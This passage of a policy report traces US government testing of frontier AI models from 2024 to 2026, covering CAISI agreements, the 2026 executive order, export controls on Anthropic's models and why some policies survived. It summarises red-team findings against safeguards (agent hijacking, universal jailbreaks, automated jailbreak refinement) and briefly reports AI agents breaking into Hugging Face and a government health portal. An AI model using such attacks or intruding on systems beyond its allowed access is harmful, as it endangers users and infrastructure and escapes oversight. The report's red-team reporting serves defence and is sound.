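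This informal arrangement proved fairly durable. NIST presented the agreements as building on EO 14110 and on the companies' earlier voluntary commitments, but their legal force did not depend on the order. When Trump revoked it, the agreements stayed in place unless one side chose to leave, and neither company had much reason to. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack a system and how). Some of that expertise would be hard for a private company to build itself.

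### What did the tests find in 2025?

After the joint American and British reports of late 2024, the most detailed accounts of testing came from the companies. On 12 September 2025, both described their work with the two governments.

One of the systems that CAISI tested was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts what happened:

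1. CAISI got early access to the product, which helped its team learn how the system worked. The team later attacked the released version.
2. The team found two new security flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless to attackers, because other protections in the product stood in the way.
3. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an AI agent from its task. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.
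4. CAISI reported the attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI gave them versions of its models without certain guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

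The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content. Toward the end of the testing, the testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

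Both governments also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They tested several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept testing after release. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones.

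The testers found that hidden instructions and disguised requests could get past early versions of the classifiers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would not have fixed the underlying weakness. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked.

These are the companies' own accounts, and a company can choose which flaws to disclose. The companies had already fixed most of the problems they describe. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work with the British institute led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies for details. The accounts are still fairly credible, since OpenAI would gain little by inventing an attack that worked half the time on its own product.

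But they cover only part of what AI safety researchers worry about. All the work they describe in detail concerned outside attackers and people who misuse a model. None of it tested whether a model would act against its operator's wishes when no attacker was involved. Lutnick's list of priorities also omitted that risk.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier agreements as those signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. That is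 true only if Meta is not counted as a major frontier lab.

The table compares what NIST announced on each occasion.

| Feature | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Testing before and after release | Yes | Yes |
| Research | On abilities, risks and ways to reduce risks | On abilities and security |
| Models with reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently provide them |
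| Testing in classified environments | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Understanding international AI competition | Not mentioned | One of the purposes |
| Role for the British institute | Collaboration on feedback to companies | Not mentioned |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Some of these differences may reflect what NIST chose to announce. Anthropic, for example, was already giving government testers unprotected models in 2025.

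By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. If the count starts in August 2024, that is about two a month. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST does not name the models, give the results, or explain whether testing one model for three kinds of risk counts as one evaluation or three.

Anthropic's agreement survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon over guardrails on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's products over six months, and that two lawsuits were still open in May. The government evidently still wanted to know what Anthropic's models could do.

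The companies may have preferred voluntary testing to mandatory reviews. A day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering requiring reviews of new models. The negotiations must have started earlier, so those reports alone cannot explain the agreements. OpenAI, at least, seems to value the center's work, because by August it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

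### How does an evaluation work?

CAISI's small staff do not have to test models alone. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring in specialists from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
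- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce kept its name under Trump, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. It was almost eighteen months old by then, although *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article from that month, describes it as new.

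NIST's announcements describe roughly this process:

1. A developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before release. It frequently reduces or removes the safeguards first, because a model that refuses a dangerous request gives testers little idea of what it could do if someone got around the refusal.
2. CAISI tests the model for national security risks, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. They can do some of this work in classified environments, where a weapons specialist could ask questions that are themselves secret.
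3. Evaluators from the other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.
4. CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change anything.

The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. For most of the 40 evaluations, the public does not know which model CAISI tested, what it found, or whether the developer released the model without fixing a problem. Even less information has been available since June 2026, when CAISI reportedly paused its public reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that, as of 10 September, the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

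Some general lessons reach the public. According to ExecutiveGov, the October 2026 practices for handling AI incidents drew on the center's experience of testing frontier models. But general advice doesn't let anyone check the method used in a particular test, which matters a great deal when the model is an agent. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

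The taskforce may also have weakened since May. It had carried out part of NSM-25, which required agencies to share test results with the center until Trump rescinded the memorandum in June. Agencies can still lend each other experts without a presidential directive.

### Cooperation with Britain

The American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing in 2024, and their AI institutes kept working together after Trump took office. In September 2025, NIST wrote that the institutes were still cooperating on standards and on understanding the most advanced models. They later evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

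The British institute also tests American models under its own voluntary arrangements with developers. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which summarizes a Politico report. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

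A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The concern was plausible. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that a day earlier Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American systems, officials have a reason to fix them before more people can use it. But Britain is a close ally with a larger testing body, and a delay leaves its experts less time to find problems before release.

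The effect of the White House's request is uncertain. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organizations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month. The request may not have been the only reason, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. However, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee.

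On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the report, but neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. If the Telegraph is right, the restriction lasted less than three weeks after it became public. British testers still need companies to share their models voluntarily and the White House to allow it.

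### The International Network

The United States also belongs to a wider group of testing bodies, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). It hosted the group's first meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, where it launched the network with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The members are technical organizations, and their main work together is comparing and improving ways to test AI.

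In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American preferences may also have influenced the choice, since Lutnick had removed "safety" from the American institute's name six months earlier. But Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name.

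The United States was still a member when the Network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. It builds on a NIST document, NIST AI 800-2, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is a better sign of an active American role than membership alone.

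The Network and the American government have diverged on publishing evaluations. After the San Diego meeting, members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, and that people without technical training should be able to understand the main findings. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* adds that members had not settled how much to share about dangerous abilities. Canada's institute later proposed that evaluators clearly state each test's purpose and method and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on weapons or jailbreaks.

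### Survival, growth or loss?

Government testing of American models has grown, but it provides weaker public oversight than it did in late 2024. The growth is still valuable because more developers take part, more agencies contribute expertise, and developers can fix flaws before attackers use them. For example, OpenAI's fix to ChatGPT Agent protected its users even though the company did not describe the flaw publicly until September.

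Publication matters most when a developer doesn't act on a finding. The center cannot block a release or order a change, so a company that ignores a warning has little to fear unless the public hears about it. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. There is no comparable federal safety standard for frontier models. Published results were therefore one of the few ways the center could put pressure on developers, and covering five companies instead of two doesn't make up for losing them.

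Private evaluators may fill part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and models still in development, and OpenAI expects public reports to follow, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public may therefore learn more from testers OpenAI selected than from government testers.

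Companies can limit what private evaluators see, or stop working with them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. The best answer is probably that government specialists can test models against classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

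## Did the government return to overseeing frontier models in 2026?

Yes, though the government did not bring back Biden's rules. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. But ten days later, his Commerce Department applied export controls that led Anthropic to take two models off the market. By the end of June, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit the first release of its newest model.

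### Mythos and the withdrawn draft

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 organizations but withheld it from the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in software. OpenAI announced a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Mondaq (2026), the two systems changed the administration's approach to AI by showing the danger to critical infrastructure. By 5 May the White House was preparing to become "a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

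Cybersecurity had already been among Lutnick's priorities for CAISI in 2025, but now the White House itself took an interest and began to consider making reviews compulsory.

Officials disagreed about how far oversight should go. Some publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Others wanted to avoid anything that looked like regulation. Politico published a leaked draft of an order on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then abruptly canceled it.

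*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the draft. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences. The government's maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult. The draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the campaign shortened the review but did not change the basic design.

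### What the order set up

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process for frontier models. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), describes these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
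2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
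4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum, and they run before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order does not require government approval for a release. It also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters because a company that gets a powerful model early can fix its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

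The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, it would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its voluntary agreements, which it had extended to five companies in May.

Section 3 ends with a ban on using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The ban limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the ban does not address export controls.

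Lennett quotes two opposite criticisms of the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had also criticized EO 14110, called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to control other aspects of AI, including content. The order's text better supports Sanders's criticism, since a developer could ignore the whole process without penalty, but events later that month gave more support to Thierer's.

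### The unpublished framework

White House officials said on 3 August that they had finished the framework by the deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies.

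Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. They gave these details to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and places no restrictions on them after release.
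- During the 30-day review, companies would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

One person summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers that they would know one when they made it. This definition is looser than the one the order called for. The NSA may not have had a usable threshold by August, or officials may have kept it from the people who spoke to Axios. In September, companies still could not tell which officials would review their models. They also could not take a copy of the framework home, because the White House had barred them from scanning or photographing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

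Excluding open models leaves a large gap in oversight. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a test before release is the government's only chance to find a problem in time. Officials may have reasoned that the most worrying open models are Chinese and that their developers would never volunteer for testing. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He is right, but that does not explain why American developers of open models should be left out. Some people in the open-model business also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear "government-approved", according to Fortune (2026).

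Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The question became urgent in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, but it is harder to justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the terms on which companies hand one over. Developers outside the meetings cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, and Congress and outside researchers cannot judge whether the rules are adequate.

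Because the framework focuses on release, it does not cover some of the most serious incidents of the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar breaches by its own models. People familiar with the framework told Axios that it had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

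### The export-control directive

The government's most forceful intervention came before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

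Events then moved quickly:

- **12 June:** Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter barred unlicensed access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.
- **23 June:** An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.
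- **26 June:** Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak that revealed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

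Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has given little public evidence for its side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, declined to tell Congress whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models, according to S&P Global. But Anthropic writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI rated the safeguards highly while other officials thought that even a narrow failure was too dangerous in a model this capable.

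### Was the directive legal?

Export law normally concerns sending goods, software or technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The main question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt releases the model's technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably does not count as an export, because users see its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. The nearest comparison is ordinary software, where the rules for deemed exports leave out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

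Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Repeated access could transfer some of the original model's abilities without anyone seeing its weights. According to the essay, this reply is unpersuasive because distillation is also a slow, indirect way to extract technology, much like reconstructing source code.

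Commerce's past practice further weakens its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress has also not passed the bill that would give the bureau power over remote access.

The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that rule to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Because the government lifted the controls within three weeks, the courts may never decide whether the rule can be used this way.

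### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before its planned launch. At the government's request, it limited the 26 June release to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access one customer at a time. The general release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI's tests had not put the model in the company's highest category of cyber risk. In one evaluation, the model found bugs and some building blocks for attacks on the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. It presented its cooperation as the quickest route to a wide release.

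OpenAI could legally have refused. But Anthropic's models were still under export controls that day, so OpenAI's executives could see what might happen if officials were unhappy with a launch. Mondaq had written that participation might become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out risked national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. A person familiar with the August framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

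Anthropic had worked with officials before the launch, and Commerce imposed controls anyway. The evidence therefore does not show that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to cooperate, and companies could reasonably conclude that voluntary testing would not protect them from a sudden order. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power for testing, and dedicated staff. Some of this continued earlier work, but the timing probably strengthened the government's bargaining position.

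Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more predictable process. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that sets out a transparent and fair procedure. If such a law had existed in June, Commerce would have had clearer authority to act, and Anthropic would have had a clearer way to contest the evidence.

### Gold Eagle

The June order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

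AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Several companies may scan the same code, report the same flaw, or send false alarms. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which patches to prepare and distribute first. Open-source software projects and companies that run critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

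At the launch of Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) named the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Defense Department as participants. It did not name CAISI, and the order had not given Commerce a role in the clearinghouse either. That choice is defensible because Gold Eagle repairs software and does not evaluate models, but it left the government's main group of model testers with no announced part in its largest new program on AI and cybersecurity. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the practical concern that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

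### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

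The accord is similar in form to the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House obtained in 2023. It gives company boards more responsibility, and an outside auditor could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore.

EO 14434 changed only the government's vocabulary, making "super intelligence" its official term for AI. Guidance the Marine Corps issued in October leaves the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

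Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could matter more. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Bessent's department already runs Gold Eagle and helped design the framework for testing models. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

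Since the November elections the administration has mostly added to this structure. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it will also take over the work of the task force that challenges state AI laws. The new task force can help prosecute people who misuse AI, but it has no announced role in testing models.

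The elections may do more to inform the public. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies. Their committees could also demand the unpublished framework and the evidence behind the June directive.

### Restored, replaced or merely similar?

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in EO 14110. The table compares how the two administrations handled frontier models.

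| Feature | EO 14110 | Measures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or a very large computing cluster | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold; the framework reportedly refers to state-of-the-art closed models with national security risks |
| Legal force | Mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary access; separate use of export controls against one developer |
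| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and evasion of human control | Cyber risks in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
| Lead agency | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the process; the NSA director designates models |
| Timing | Reports on current and planned training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power over releases | None | None in the order; Commerce claimed it under export law |
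| Publicity | Thresholds and proposed reporting rule published | Order published; benchmark classified and framework withheld |

The claim that Trump restored Biden's system is the weakest, because his order does not bring back the compute-reporting requirement. Under Biden's rule, Commerce would have learned of a large model while its developer was still planning or training it. Under the 2026 framework, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when major changes are harder to make.

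CAISI was already testing unreleased models before the June order, although the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before release. The order moved decision-making toward the Treasury and the security agencies and brought the work much more White House attention.

Biden's measures are most accurately described as "replaced", though the new ones are not equivalent. The government has been more directly involved in releases under the new measures than it was under EO 14110, which Biden's officials never used to take a model off the market. But the new measures cover fewer kinds of danger and depend more on officials' discretion. A model that could help a novice design a pathogen clearly fell within Biden's definition, but it would qualify under the 2026 framework only if officials decided that this danger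 counted among "national security risks".

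## Why did some functions survive and others not?

Trump's officials mostly kept the functions they had a use for, and in 2025 companies' wishes probably mattered more than a function's legal form. Much of this is inference, because officials rarely explained why they kept one function and dropped another. Political scientists have studied which executive orders later presidents revoke and which agencies the government closes. Based on the averages they found, both EO 14110 and the AI Safety Institute were likely to survive 2025. The institute did, but Trump revoked the order.

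### Which executive orders do presidents revoke?

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis, which estimates what affects how long something lasts. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, summarizes three of her findings. Presidents are less likely to revoke an order if it rests on a statute, if it concerns foreign policy, or if the president who issued it faced a Congress controlled by the other party. Thrower's theory is that presidents facing such a Congress tend to issue more moderate orders.

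The manuscript also reports its own results for 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents had revoked about a third of them. The odds that a president would revoke an order in a given year were 86 percent lower when the other party controlled Congress. Long orders and prominent ones were more likely to be changed.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended Thrower's data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial orders. An order had an average 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and a successor from the opposing party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points.

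Presidents less often revoked orders whose results are hard to undo, such as those that give away government property, alter it, or assign it to a particular use. They revoked 21 percent of these, compared with 30 percent of other orders. For example, Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but the barriers already built stayed up, and the government still had to cancel contracts.

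These estimates are less reliable than they look. When Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data, they found that 65 orders were credited to the wrong revoking president and that adding or removing control variables could change the direction of most of the main effects. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent. An article on Good Authority, a political science site, found that presidents reversed orders about as often after a change of party (7.8 percent) as after a handover within the same party (7.1 percent). It suggests this may be because most orders are routine.

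Formal revocation is also a narrow measure of whether a policy survives, because agencies can ignore orders that are still in force, as they largely did with parts of Trump's first-term AI orders. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower calls for more research on when, how and why agencies carry out presidents' directives.

Biden signed EO 14110 while Republicans controlled the House, which favored its survival. Most of its other features counted against it. The order was very long and well publicized, its assignments were easy to stop, and Trump took office with Republican majorities in both chambers. Even so, with an average of 11 percent as the starting point, none of the measured effects is large enough to make revocation likely.

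The averages failed because 2025 was so unusual. Trump revoked 91 of Biden's executive orders in January and February, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. That was 56 percent of Biden's 162 orders in about six weeks. In his first 100 days, Biden had revoked 42 of Trump's 220 first-term orders, or 19 percent.

An order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier ones, which Lawfare overlooks when it calls EO 14148 the most extensive set of revocations in a single order. Reagan's White House described the orders he revoked as obsolete or inactive, whereas Trump was revoking recent policies he disagreed with. The Republican platform had singled out EO 14110, so anyone who had read the platform could have predicted that order's revocation better than the statistical models did.

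### Which agencies does the government close?

The best-known evidence for the old belief in American politics that government agencies almost never end is a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman, which found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) argues that Kaufman's sample favored durable agencies because it left out those that were both created and closed between 1923 and 1973.

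Lewis instead studied 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 percent, although he gives the figure as 62 percent.

He then estimated what changes an agency's hazard rate, which is roughly its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. In his model, a factor with coefficient *b* multiplies the hazard rate by e^*b*. The most relevant estimates are:

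| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | −0.73 | Multiplied by 0.48 |
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | 0.52 | Multiplied by 1.68 |
| One party controls the White House and Congress | 0.67 | Multiplied by 1.95 |
| Republican president | 0.38 | Multiplied by 1.46 |

The last three factors all applied to the AI Safety Institute in 2025. Compared with a similar body under another Democratic president and a divided government, its risk would have been:

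e^(0.52 + 0.67 + 0.38) = e^1.57 ≈ 4.8 times as high

A statute would have reduced that to about 2.3 times. But on average only about 4 percent of agencies in the data ended each year, so even at a fivefold risk the institute was likely to survive 2025.

This is a rough exercise. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual, so the institute might not belong in his data. He also did not count a name change alone as the end of an agency. The institute kept its place in NIST and most of its technical work, so by his definition it survived both renamings.

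His study also explains why it makes sense to follow functions as well as agencies. In 1995 Republicans in Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

### Six explanations and ten functions

There are six plausible reasons why a function might have survived:

1. Congress had required it by statute.
2. Agencies had finished the work before January 2025.
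3. Companies could choose whether to take part.
4. Industry wanted it.
5. Officials could justify it as national security or as competition with China.
6. It was cheap and little known, so nobody bothered to end it.

In the table, "power only" means a statute allowed but did not require the government to do something. "Unclear" means there is little evidence of what companies wanted.

| Function | Statute | Finished | Companies could decline | Industry support | Security or competition | Cheap and little known | Outcome by late 2026 |
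|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheap only | Survived and grew, with less publication |
| Reports on the largest models | Power only | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Cheap only | Ended |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Power only | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Little known only | Proposed; no final rule confirmed |
| Yearly inventories of agencies' AI | Yes | No | Applies to agencies | Unclear | No | Yes | Survived |
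| Safeguards for agencies' riskiest AI | Guidance required, but not its content | Partly | Applies to agencies | Unclear | No | Little known only | Survived in a weaker form |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Revision missed its 2025 deadline |
| Shared computing for researchers | Power only | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little known only | Survived |
| Data centers on federal land | No | No | Yes | Mixed | Yes | No | Order revoked, aim kept |
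| Worldwide limits on chip exports | Power only | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | No | Never enforced, then replaced |
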